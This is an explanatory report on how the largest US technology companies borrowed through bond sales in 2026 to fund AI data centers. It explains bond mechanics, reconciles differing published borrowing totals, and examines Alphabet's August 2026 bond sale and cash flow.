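# How US technology companies borrowed $223 billion in 2026 to build AI infrastructure

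## What was reported in September 2026, and how companies borrow by selling bonds

In 2026 the largest US technology companies turned to borrowing to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). They raised much of the money by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade with one another. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal outlined a note on this borrowing in its 4 September 2026 report, *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies who writes the newsletter *GREED & fear*, wrote the note.

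Wood wrote that the companies had raised $223 billion by selling bonds so far in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Other analysts give different totals. He called the present phase of AI investment inflationary because it uses large amounts of resources such as chips and electricity. He argued that the companies now compete with governments to borrow long-term, which makes long-term interest rates harder to hold down. He estimated that AI investment accounted for nearly 48% of the rise in real GDP (the country's output adjusted for inflation) over the four quarters to mid-2026.

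### What the companies are paying for

Analysts call these borrowers hyperscalers, meaning the few companies that run very large cloud data centers. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, lists five: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft and Oracle. Their spending on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and power equipment, is called capital expenditure, or capex.

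The companies tell investors how much capex they expect, and they mostly raised those forecasts during 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares what four of them expected in January with what they expected at the end of October. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | Expected 2026 capex, January | Expected 2026 capex, October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
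| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October figures add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that this is nearly three times what the same four companies spent two years earlier. Larger totals in the press usually include more companies. For example, the $828 billion total in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, uses the top of each range and includes as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* includes Oracle instead of SpaceX and estimates $775 billion for 2026, up from about $448 billion in 2025.

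Most of this money goes into computing equipment. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking gear, and 35% to data centers. Estimates for individual sites show a similar split. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates the cost of a campus for training AI models that draws 200 megawatts of power, as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building and its fittings cost about $2.2 billion, the substations and grid connections another $0.4 billion, and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, a little over two thirds of the $8.2 billion total. For larger sites, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else per gigawatt (1,000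 megawatts) of server power.

Power and cooling cost so much because AI chips run hot and sit close together. In an older data center, one rack (a cabinet of servers) might draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could cool it. A rack of current AI chips can draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Air can't carry that heat away fast enough, so operators pipe liquid directly to the chips. They also need their own substations and high-voltage lines because these campuses run near full load day and night.

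### How a bond works

A company that sells a bond borrows money from investors and promises to pay them regular interest and return the full sum (the principal) on a set date (the maturity). The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of the principal. The company normally fixes the coupon on the day of the sale and pays the interest in two installments a year. Investors can resell the bond whenever they find a buyer, and the company then pays whoever holds it.

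Investors trade bonds at changing prices, so the coupon alone doesn't determine what a buyer earns. A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it to maturity. When the price falls, the yield rises, because a new buyer pays less for the same future payments.

Investors compare a company's yield with the yield on US government bonds, known as Treasuries, of the same maturity. They consider the government the borrower least likely to default, so the extra yield a company pays, called the spread, compensates them for the added risk. Bond traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 75 basis points is 0.75 percentage points. After Alphabet raised $20 billion in February 2026, John Atkins, who edits US bond coverage at the research firm PitchBook, said the company had paid "very, very skinny spreads", according to Axios' *Google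 and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree*.

The spread investors want depends heavily on the borrower's credit rating. Agencies such as S&P Global and Moody's grade companies on how likely they are to repay. Investment-grade ratings run from AAA down to BBB- (Baa3 in Moody's notation), and bonds rated lower are called high-yield or "junk" bonds. The distinction matters because many pension funds and insurers have rules that limit their holdings of junk bonds. All five hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, though Oracle's is well below the other four.

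### From filing to final price

The sale itself can be over in a day. A company must first register its bonds with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Big, established companies can move this fast largely because they keep a general registration on file, called a shelf, and add a short document describing the new bonds for each sale.

The company also hires banks to find buyers. Alphabet hired six for the sale it prepared in August 2026: Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, according to Richter (2026), in *One Thing Is Clear about the AI Boom*. Alphabet planned to divide the sale into as many as ten parts, called tranches, each with its own interest rate and a maturity of two to 40 years. Investors want different maturities. Corporate pension funds and life insurers traditionally buy the longest bonds, as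 Fortune (2026) noted, because they owe money to pensioners and policyholders decades from now.

On the morning of the sale, the banks announce a rough initial price, such as a spread of about 100 basis points over the ten-year Treasury. Fund managers reply with the amount they would buy, and some add the lowest spread they would accept. The banks collect these replies in an order book. If orders far exceed the amount on offer, the banks lower the spread, perhaps to 80 basis points and then to 75, and watch how many investors drop out.

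Alphabet's August sale drew $115 billion of orders when the company was planning to raise $20 billion to $25 billion. Order totals like this somewhat overstate demand, because investors know they will receive only part of what they ask for in a popular sale, so many ask for more than they want.

Once the order book settles, the banks fix the final spread, add it to the Treasury yield at that moment, and set the coupon so that the bond sells at or just below its face value. They buy the bonds from the company for slightly less than investors pay, keep the difference as their fee, and decide how much each investor gets. The company receives the cash a few days later. It often has to offer a little more yield than its existing bonds pay to attract buyers. Traders call this extra yield the new-issue concession, and they take a rise in it as a sign that investors already own as much of the debt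 as they want.

### What $1 billion costs to borrow

Suppose a company sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds when the ten-year Treasury yields 4.75%, and investors want a spread of 75 basis points. The company pays 4.75% plus 0.75%, or 5.50%. It owes $55 million of interest a year, or $550 million over the decade, and must then repay the $1 billion.

Both inputs are close to market levels in autumn 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield was around 5% in late September, according to Kitco News' *Rising inflation risks and bond yields put portfolio diversification back in focus* (2026). The average spread on investment-grade bonds, in basis points, was in the high 70s at the end of November, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages investment-grade bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may hold the hyperscalers' debt.

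If investors demand 50 basis points more, the rate becomes 6.00% and the yearly interest $60 million, so the company pays an extra $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. A half-point rise in the Treasury yield would cost it the same, even if investors' view of the company had not changed. If either increase comes after the sale, the company still pays $55 million a year and the bondholders bear the loss. Their bonds pay 5.50% when investors now demand 6.00%, so the price of the whole issue drops to about $963 million.

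Interest of 50 basis points on $223 billion of bonds comes to roughly $1.1 billion a year. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. Even a sharp rise in spreads would therefore add little to the strongest borrowers' costs. In October, Wood reported a smaller rise of 13 to 16 basis points since early June for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to 龙's article *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Wider spreads are more useful as a sign of how much more lenders are willing to lend, and they do the most harm to companies with weak ratings and little profit to spare.

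### Why companies with so much cash borrow

For most of their history, these companies had little need to borrow. They sold advertising, software and cloud services at high margins and paid for their investments with what they earned. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank owned by central banks), found that the companies had long had substantially less debt than other US firms.

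The five companies' capex has grown much faster than their operating cash flow, which is the cash that the business brings in before any investment. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, the two would be equal around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, would be zero for the group as a whole.

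Epoch AI's extrapolation had free cash flow turning negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but both companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, as did Amazon. A single quarter can be misleading, and Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall partly reflected a European fine and the cost of building up stock of its own AI chips for sale. But free cash flow also fell over the full year. At Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, it fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year before, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive in the third quarter, and Brill names it as the only major hyperscaler that had issued no debt in 2026.

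All five hyperscalers remained profitable while their cash ran short. This is possible because a company pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from its profits gradually over the server's life, a practice called depreciation. If it buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, its cash falls by $6 billion now and its profit by about $1 billion a year.

A company in this position could also sell new shares, but that dilutes existing shareholders. If a company with 1,000 shares sells 100 more, each old share's claim on the profits shrinks by about 9%. Bondholders have no claim on the profits beyond their interest, so shareholders keep the gain if the data centers pay off, though the company owes the interest even if they don't. Bonds also have a tax advantage, because US companies can deduct most interest from their taxable profit but can't deduct dividends. Aldasoro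 and colleagues wrote in January that prices of AI shares swing widely and that the periods in which a company can sell new ones on good terms are short.

Alphabet still sold $85 billion of equity earlier in 2026, according to Richter. By June, the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

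The hyperscalers also freed up cash by buying back fewer of their own shares, a way of returning profits to shareholders, but they have little left to cut. Bank of America's strategists put their buybacks at $105 billion in 2024 and at an annual rate of about $14 billion in 2026, according to 卜's *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆*, also on Wallstreetcn. Stopping the remaining buybacks would pay for about a week of capex at 2026 rates.

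Debt is also attractive because it spreads the cost of a data center over the years it earns money, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. This works better for the buildings than for the servers inside them. Alphabet expects its data centers to last between seven and 40 years but its servers generally only six, so a 40-year bond would outlast six generations of servers. A company that borrows for that long is counting on its future business as a whole to repay the debt and pay for replacement chips. The cost of replacing chips depends heavily on how long they stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year to own and run if the computing equipment lasts seven years, and about $13 billion if it lasts three.

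## How the $223 billion was counted, and how far borrowing has gone since

Wood's total was one of at least a dozen that banks, data companies and news outlets published in 2026, ranging from $132 billion to more than $680 billion. Differences in date, borrower and currency explain most of that range and also show where Wood's figures probably came from.

### The likely source of Wood's figures

The Free Press Journal names no data source for Wood's $223 billion or for the $108 billion of 2025. Two earlier reports also put the 2025 total at $108 billion. *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More Than In the Last* (Duprey, 2026) uses figures from Dealogic, a company that records securities sales, and reports that the five hyperscalers sold $159 billion of bonds in the first five months of 2026. *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高* (智通财经, 2026), published on 18 August by a Chinese financial news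 site, puts the hyperscalers' total for the year so far at nearly $220 billion. Its bond market totals come from Bloomberg, and its hyperscaler figures probably do too, though the article doesn't say so outright.

The successive counts are also consistent with one another. Prior (2026), in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels*, put borrowing by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at roughly $194 billion on 7 August, when Alphabet was preparing to sell another $25 billion of bonds. Together these make $219 billion, in line with the "nearly $220 billion" of mid-August. By then Alphabet was planning its first bonds in Australian dollars. Wood wrote that Alphabet raised $29 billion in August, $4 billion more than its US dollar sale, and adding that $4 billion brings the total to $223 billion.

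Wood therefore very probably used a running count by Bloomberg or Dealogic, updated to the end of August. The two counts agree on 2025, so there is no way to tell which one it was.

### From $223 billion to about $300 billion

The total barely changed over the next two months. Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, put it at $228.8 billion on 8 October, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, found no AI-related bond sale of $3 billion or more in September or the first half of October, according to *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. He thought the lull might end within two months.

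On 29 October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first such sale in the US since 2017 (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*). Goldman counted five sales in about a week, which raised $67 billion and brought the five hyperscalers' total for the year to $296 billion. The Chinese news wire 财联社 reported those numbers on 8 November in *高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), as did a longer article from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

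Both reports rely on Goldman, so they don't confirm each other, but the companies' own filings support the figure. In *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, Moltzen (2026) added up what Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed from 29 October to 5 November and got $50 billion plus €15 billion. At the exchange rate 智通财经 used for Alphabet's euro bonds in May, €15 billion is about $17.7 billion, so the four companies borrowed just under $68 billion.

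Alphabet then borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars (about US$4.4 billion) on 19 November. That brought the five companies' 2026 borrowing to roughly $300 billion by early December, nearly 2.8 times the 2025 total. The figure could be slightly higher if Goldman and Moltzen both missed a small debt sale.

Brill's article of 30 November gave lower figures: $63 billion in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies for Amazon, $45 billion and about $35 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. These add up to $229 billion, almost exactly the total before 29 October, so they were evidently a month old. They leave out the autumn sales by Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, and Brill's remark that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026 was no longer true. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the five companies' total as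 a range of $228 billion to $296 billion, but the lower number is an earlier total.

### Why the published totals differ

Microsoft had sold no debt before 29 October, so counts of four hyperscalers and counts of five gave the same total until then. Including Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, does change the total. Ma (2026), in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, reports that S&P Global's count, which included Nvidia and other related companies, had reached $225 billion by late July. Atkins lists a $25 billion Nvidia sale among the year's largest. Adding it to Prior's $194 billion gives $219 billion, which closes most of the gap with S&P Global's count.

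Currency makes a bigger difference. The fund manager Vanguard counted $132 billion for the five hyperscalers up to 31 July, according to Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Dealogic had already counted $159 billion two months earlier, so it must include bonds in other currencies that Vanguard leaves out. PitchBook, where Atkins works, counts only senior notes sold in the US market. (Senior notes are ordinary bonds, repaid before a company's junior debt if it fails.) Its total was $182 billion on 30 October. Without Microsoft's $25 billion and Alphabet's $25 billion in August, it matches Vanguard's $132 billion. The hyperscalers raised the missing $70 billion or so abroad, nearly all of it for Amazon and Alphabet.

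Some analysts also add the debt of project companies, which borrow to build a data center and then lease it to a hyperscaler. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan included these companies and Nvidia, and reached about $320 billion in September, according to *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼* (卜, 2026). *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (智通财经, 2026) reports a count of nearly $368 billion for hyperscalers and data center developers together as of late October. Project debt may also explain why Bank of America's total for 2025, $121 billion, is much higher than PitchBook's $93.3 billion when both cover the US market, but too little of Bank of America's method is public to be sure.

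The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has the widest measure. It counted more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026). The total covers debt from any company and includes project finance as well as ordinary bonds, but only some private deals. According to EconoTimes, the Fed included bonds sold under Rule 144A, which large institutions can buy and resell among themselves, but excluded placements that a borrower negotiates directly with a few lenders under another exemption.

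A count of bonds excludes bank loans. Analysts can reasonably count convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for the company's shares, as either bonds or share sales. The $255 billion that Axios reported in June was much larger than Dealogic's total because it included both bank loans and convertible bonds.

| Counted to (2026) | 2026 total | All of 2025 | Source | Borrowers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
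| End of May | $159 billion | $108 billion | Dealogic, in Duprey | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
| Late July | $225 billion | not given | S&P Global, in Ma | Hyperscalers, Nvidia and related companies | Bonds, currencies not given |
| 31 July | $132 billion | $93.3 billion | Vanguard, in Chief Investment Officer | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently US market only |
| 7 August | $194 billion | not given | Prior | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
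| 17 August | nearly $220 billion | $108 billion | Probably Bloomberg, in 智通财经 | Hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
| Early September | $223 billion | $108 billion | Wood, in Free Press Journal | Hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
| September | $320 billion | not given | JPMorgan, in 卜 | Five hyperscalers and Nvidia | Bonds and project-company debt |
| 8 October | $228.8 billion | not given | Tianfeng, in 金融界 | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
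| Late October | $368 billion | not given | 智通财经 | Hyperscalers and data center developers | Bonds worldwide |
| October | over $680 billion | not given | Federal Reserve, in 樊 | All borrowers for advanced computing | Bonds, project finance and some private deals |
| 30 October | $182 billion | $93.3 billion | PitchBook, in Atkins | Five hyperscalers | Senior notes, US market only |
| About 5 November | $296 billion | not given | Goldman Sachs, in 华尔街见闻 | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, apparently all currencies |
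| (2025 only) | | $121 billion | Bank of America, in 智通财经 | Five hyperscalers | US corporate bonds |

Mixing rows distorts the growth rate. Wood's $223 billion is 2.1 times the matching total for 2025 but only 1.8 times Bank of America's.

Comparisons with the same date a year earlier need even more care. The $368 billion borrowed by late October was more than six times the figure for the same point in 2025, so that earlier figure must have been under $62 billion. The five hyperscalers alone borrowed $108 billion in 2025, so they seem to have done over 40% of that year's borrowing in its last two months. The 974% rise that S&P Global reported for the first half of 2026 is large partly because the companies had borrowed so little by mid-2025.

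### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Goldman started the year assuming that the hyperscalers would cover 33% of their capex with bonds. By early November they had reached 36%, according to 华尔街见闻. If Goldman's capex estimate stayed the same, its original forecast was about $270 billion for the full year, and the companies passed that with almost two months to go. (The article prints Goldman's upper limit as $25 billion, an obvious misprint, since Microsoft raised that much in one day.)

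Goldman's staff also misjudged the timing. In September Papai expected only one more hyperscaler sale of senior bonds before the end of the year. The bank's credit strategists thought Microsoft wouldn't need to borrow that quarter, but it sold bonds less than a day later. Amanda Lynam, one of those strategists, said the hyperscalers were rushing to borrow because their combined free cash flow was negative in the third quarter and because some were raising money early for 2027 in case lenders became less willing.

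Morgan Stanley forecast about $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026, which also looks low. The Fed's measure passed that amount by October, and a separate market estimate reported by EconoTimes in late November was $599 billion. The three figures are based on different definitions, so it is uncertain how far off the forecast was.

S&P Global's July projection, by contrast, looks too high. It had the hyperscalers and related companies on pace to borrow $400 billion in 2026. By early December, the hyperscalers had borrowed $300 billion and Nvidia $25 billion, for a total of $325 billion, and companies usually sell few bonds that month. Unless the other related companies in S&P's count borrowed heavily in the autumn, S&P overestimated, probably because it assumed that the pace of a very busy first half would continue, and the second half had a two-month gap.

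Estimates of 2027 borrowing rose quickly in the autumn. In September Papai put bond sales by hyperscalers and chip makers at about $340 billion, which was his own rough estimate, not an official Goldman forecast. He assumed companies would sell fewer shares and so borrow to fund 37.5% of their capex, up from around 30%. In November Goldman's strategists forecast $440 billion for the hyperscalers alone, and about $300 billion more for data center projects.

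Those numbers are hard to reconcile with Invesco's forecast for the companies' cash flow. Brill expects the group's free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. By Papai's figures, hyperscalers and chip makers together have only about $45 billion of debt to repay in 2027 and 2028. Even if all of it came due in 2027, the companies would need only about $245 billion. Goldman must expect a much larger cash shortfall, or expect companies to borrow for other purposes, such as dividends, acquisitions or a bigger cash reserve. Brill thinks borrowing could start to decline in 2028. That depends on capex growth slowing while cash from the business keeps rising, and the companies were still raising their spending plans in October.

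### The sum against the whole bond market

Until 2025 these companies were minor borrowers. From 2020 to 2024 they borrowed an average of about $28 billion a year according to Bank of America, and about $30 billion according to Dealogic, which puts the five-year total at roughly $150 billion. Vanguard's average is higher, at $35 billion, with a low of $17.2 billion in 2023. By Dealogic's count, the hyperscalers borrowed more in five months of 2026 than in those five years combined. That claim is popular, but Vanguard's figures don't support it, since they show $132 billion in seven months of 2026 compared with $177 billion for the five years.

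US companies of every kind sold $1.9 trillion of bonds through August 2026, 29.8% more than a year earlier, according to figures from the trade group SIFMA that Brill cites. The hyperscalers had sold about $157 billion in the US market by then, or 8% of the total. Wood's $223 billion includes bonds sold in Europe and Asia, so dividing it by the US total would overstate the share at 12%.

Their share of investment-grade bonds alone is higher. Vanguard puts it at 2% in 2024, 6% in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026. The Fed's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023. It is much larger because the Fed excludes banks and other financial companies from the market total and includes chip makers and other computing companies among the borrowers.

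New bond sales change the mix of outstanding debt more slowly. 鉅亨網 reported that in October, bonds from nine technology companies (the five hyperscalers, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the server maker Super Micro) made up just over 6% of the investment-grade bond index by value, up from under 4% a year earlier. As that share grows, fund managers who track the index have to hold more of this debt, regardless of their views on AI.

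The individual sales are also unusually big. Companies have sold $25 billion or more of bonds in a single US sale only 21 times, and ten of those sales came in 2026, according to Atkins.

Governments, banks and other companies worldwide had sold $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October. Hyperscalers and data center developers accounted for less than 6% of that total but about a third of the increase over 2025. Amazon was the year's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain, according to figures in 智通财经. Alphabet ranked second among companies. The ranking must leave out some government debt, because the US Treasury isn't on it despite borrowing far more than any of these issuers.

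## Alphabet's bond sale of August 2026

Alphabet, the year's second-largest corporate borrower, sold $25 billion of US dollar bonds on 6 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had raised its capital spending plan for the year and reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2004. The larger spending plan had helped trigger a sell-off in technology bonds.

### The ten tranches

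The table lists the sale's ten tranches. It shows each coupon next to the coupon on bonds due in the same year from Alphabet's previous dollar sale, in February.

| Due | Size | August coupon | February coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | $0.75 billion | floating | none sold |
| August 2028 | $1.25 billion | 4.500% | none sold |
| August 2029 | $0.5 billion | floating | none sold |
| August 2029 | $2 billion | 4.625% | 3.700% |
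| August 2031 | $3.5 billion | 4.875% | 4.100% |
| August 2033 | $2.5 billion | 5.200% | 4.400% |
| August 2036 | $4.5 billion | 5.450% | 4.800% |
| February 2046 | $3 billion | 6.250% | 5.500% |
| February 2056 | $4.5 billion | 6.375% | 5.650% |
| August 2066 | $2.5 billion | 6.500% | 5.750% |

The August sizes and coupons come from *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Alphabet. *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, by the banks' law firm, Davis Polk, lists the same ten tranches. The February coupons come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026).

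Two tranches have floating interest rates, which reset at regular intervals, usually every three months, to follow short-term market rates. The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026), the source for the months in the table, describes the 4.5% notes as floating, but their rate is fixed. It also gives coupons of 4.078% and 4.238% for the two floating tranches, which are probably their starting rates. Its total for the sale is $24.15 billion, but the tranches it lists add up to $25 billion.

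At those starting rates, the whole sale costs Alphabet about $1.4 billion of interest a year.

### What investors charged

Investors had become choosier in July, showing little enthusiasm for an Amazon bond sale or for bonds tied to a Meta data center in Texas, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet's banks therefore initially offered yields as much as 40 basis points above those on its existing bonds, a bigger new-issue concession than investment-grade companies usually give. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, attributed the larger concession to weaker investor demand.

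The $115 billion of orders let the banks take back part of that concession. Dina (2026) reported in *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* that only deals by Oracle and Amazon had drawn more orders among AI-related sales in 2026. The spread on the 40-year tranche fell from 155 basis points over Treasuries to 130 during the day. If the full 40-point concession applied to that tranche, about 15 points remained. The 30-year tranche probably ended with a spread close to 120 basis points, since its coupon is an eighth of a percentage point lower than the 40-year tranche's and banks usually price both maturities against the 30-year Treasury.

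Alphabet still paid higher interest rates than in February. The seven tranches with a February counterpart carry coupons 65 to 93 basis points higher, which adds about $169 million a year in interest. Some of that increase came from higher Treasury yields, which made long-term borrowing more expensive for every company. By mid-August the 30-year yield was at its highest in almost 20 years, according to 智通财经.

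The rise in yields also hurt investors who had bought in February. Their 40-year bonds pay 5.75%, but by August a nearly identical Alphabet bond yielded 6.5%. At that yield, the February bonds were worth roughly 10% less than face value. Buyers who have just taken such a loss have good reason to ask for a concession.

Alphabet pays 6.5% interest on the $2.5 billion 40-year tranche, or $162.5 million a year in two installments of $81.25 million. Over 40 years the interest comes to $6.5 billion. Alphabet must then repay the $2.5 billion, for a total of $9 billion. At February's coupon, the total interest would have been $750 million lower.

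That total makes the loan look more expensive than it is, because a dollar due in 2066 is worth far less than a dollar paid in 2026. At 6.5% interest, about $194 million invested in August 2026 would grow to $2.5 billion by August 2066. The final repayment therefore makes up only about 8% of the bond's value at issue, and the rest comes from the interest payments.

### Two dollar sales a year, and the rest of August's borrowing

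Alphabet told investors through its banks that it now plans to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. The February and August sales fit that pattern. A timetable can lower the cost of borrowing, because a large new sale tends to push down the price of a company's existing bonds. Investors will accept a lower yield if they expect no new sale until February than if they think Alphabet could sell another $25 billion of bonds next month.

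The plan covers only the US market. Three weeks after the dollar sale, Alphabet sold A$5.5 billion of bonds, its first in Australian dollars, in six tranches due between 2029 and 2046, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). It borrowed again around the start of November and sold its C$6 billion of Canadian bonds later that month.

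The Australian bonds almost certainly account for the difference between the $25 billion sale and the $29 billion that Wood reported for August. Alphabet took in $28.7 billion from new notes in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $3.7 billion more than the dollar sale, close to the value of the A$5.5 billion in Australian bonds.

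### How Alphabet ran short of cash while reporting record profits

Alphabet's capital expenditure has risen every quarter since mid-2025, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It overtook operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, at $44.9 billion against about $39.0 billion, which left free cash flow at minus $5.9 billion.

Alphabet reported a profit of $112 billion for that quarter, most of it a gain on paper. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the second quarter, lists $98 billion of income from outside its operations, mainly from a rise in the value of its stakes in other companies. These gains bring in no cash until Alphabet sells the stakes. Its operating profit, which excludes them, was $40.8 billion.

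The capex figures also lag behind what Alphabet has bought. At the end of June, it had acquired $29.1 billion of buildings and equipment that it hadn't yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

With those results, Alphabet raised its 2026 capital spending forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

In the third quarter, free cash flow fell further, to minus $9.1 billion. Most of that shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European fine Alphabet paid over its Android phone software and the $3.2 billion it spent building up inventory, probably in large part the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Without these two items, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.6 billion. The fine won't recur, but the inventory spending may, since Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory over the first nine months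 of the year.

Investors reacted badly anyway. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading. Slower growth in search advertising also contributed to the fall. The technology analyst Luke Lango called Alphabet's trouble "a ‘how do we pay for it’ problem". Demand for the new data centers wasn't the cause, since revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, had more than doubled in a year.

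### Why Alphabet doesn't say which data centers the bonds pay for

Alphabet says the money from its August bonds is for "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt", the same wording it used for its Australian bonds. This stated purpose doesn't mention AI. The shares Alphabet sold in June are more clearly linked to AI, since Gerut reports that they were meant to pay for its AI expansion.

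The wording makes little practical difference because money is interchangeable. The $25 billion from bondholders goes into the same pool as cash from advertisers and cloud customers, so nobody can tell which dollars pay for servers. Even if Alphabet set the bond money aside for a data center in Ohio, that would free up the same amount of advertising revenue for something else. Bondholders don't need to know which projects their money funds, because the whole company owes them repayment whatever happens to any one building.

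Readers can check how much money came into and went out of Alphabet in total. The table combines Alphabet's cash flow statement for the first half of 2026 with the third-quarter figures in Rijo, rounded to the nearest billion dollars.

| | January–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money in** | | | |
| Operating cash flow | 85 | 42 | 127 |
| New debt | 56 | 29 | 85 |
| New shares | 50 | 12 | 62 |
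| Total | 191 | 83 | 274 |
| **Money out** | | | |
| Capex | 81 | 51 | 132 |
| Share buybacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else, including additions to savings | 110 | 32 | 142 |
| Total | 191 | 83 | 274 |

Operating cash flow covered 96% of capex over the nine months, so one could argue that Alphabet's business paid for nearly all of its data centers and that bond and share sales funded everything else. In the first half, Alphabet's other uses of cash included $34 billion for acquisitions and intangible assets, about $20 billion for stakes in private companies, $12 billion for payments connected with employees' stock awards, and $10 billion for dividends and debt repayments. Alphabet also added about $35 billion to its cash and marketable securities.

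The same numbers equally support saying that operating cash flow paid for the acquisitions and the bonds paid for the data centers. Comparing the first half with a year earlier is a better way to see why Alphabet needed outside money. Capex rose by $41 billion, more than either acquisitions or private stakes, while operating cash flow rose by only $21 billion. Capex was thus the largest single reason Alphabet needed outside money, but acquisitions and investments together added even more to its needs.

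Suspending share buybacks helped Alphabet cover the funding gap. It spent $28.3 billion on its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. If it had kept buying at the 2025 pace, it would have needed another $28 billion in the first half of 2026 or ended June with that much less in reserve.

The table also shows that Alphabet's share sales have so far raised less than the roughly $85 billion reported in the press. The total grew to $90 billion after the banks used their right to buy more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). That total includes $20.7 billion of common stock and $19.3 billion of preferred shares, which pay a 6.25% dividend until they convert into common stock. Another $10 billion came from Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, according to Google's *Alphabet investor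 presentation* (2026). These three parts add up to the $50 billion that Alphabet received by the end of June. It seems to be selling the other $40 billion gradually, and the $12.4 billion it raised in the third quarter would leave about $28 billion to sell.

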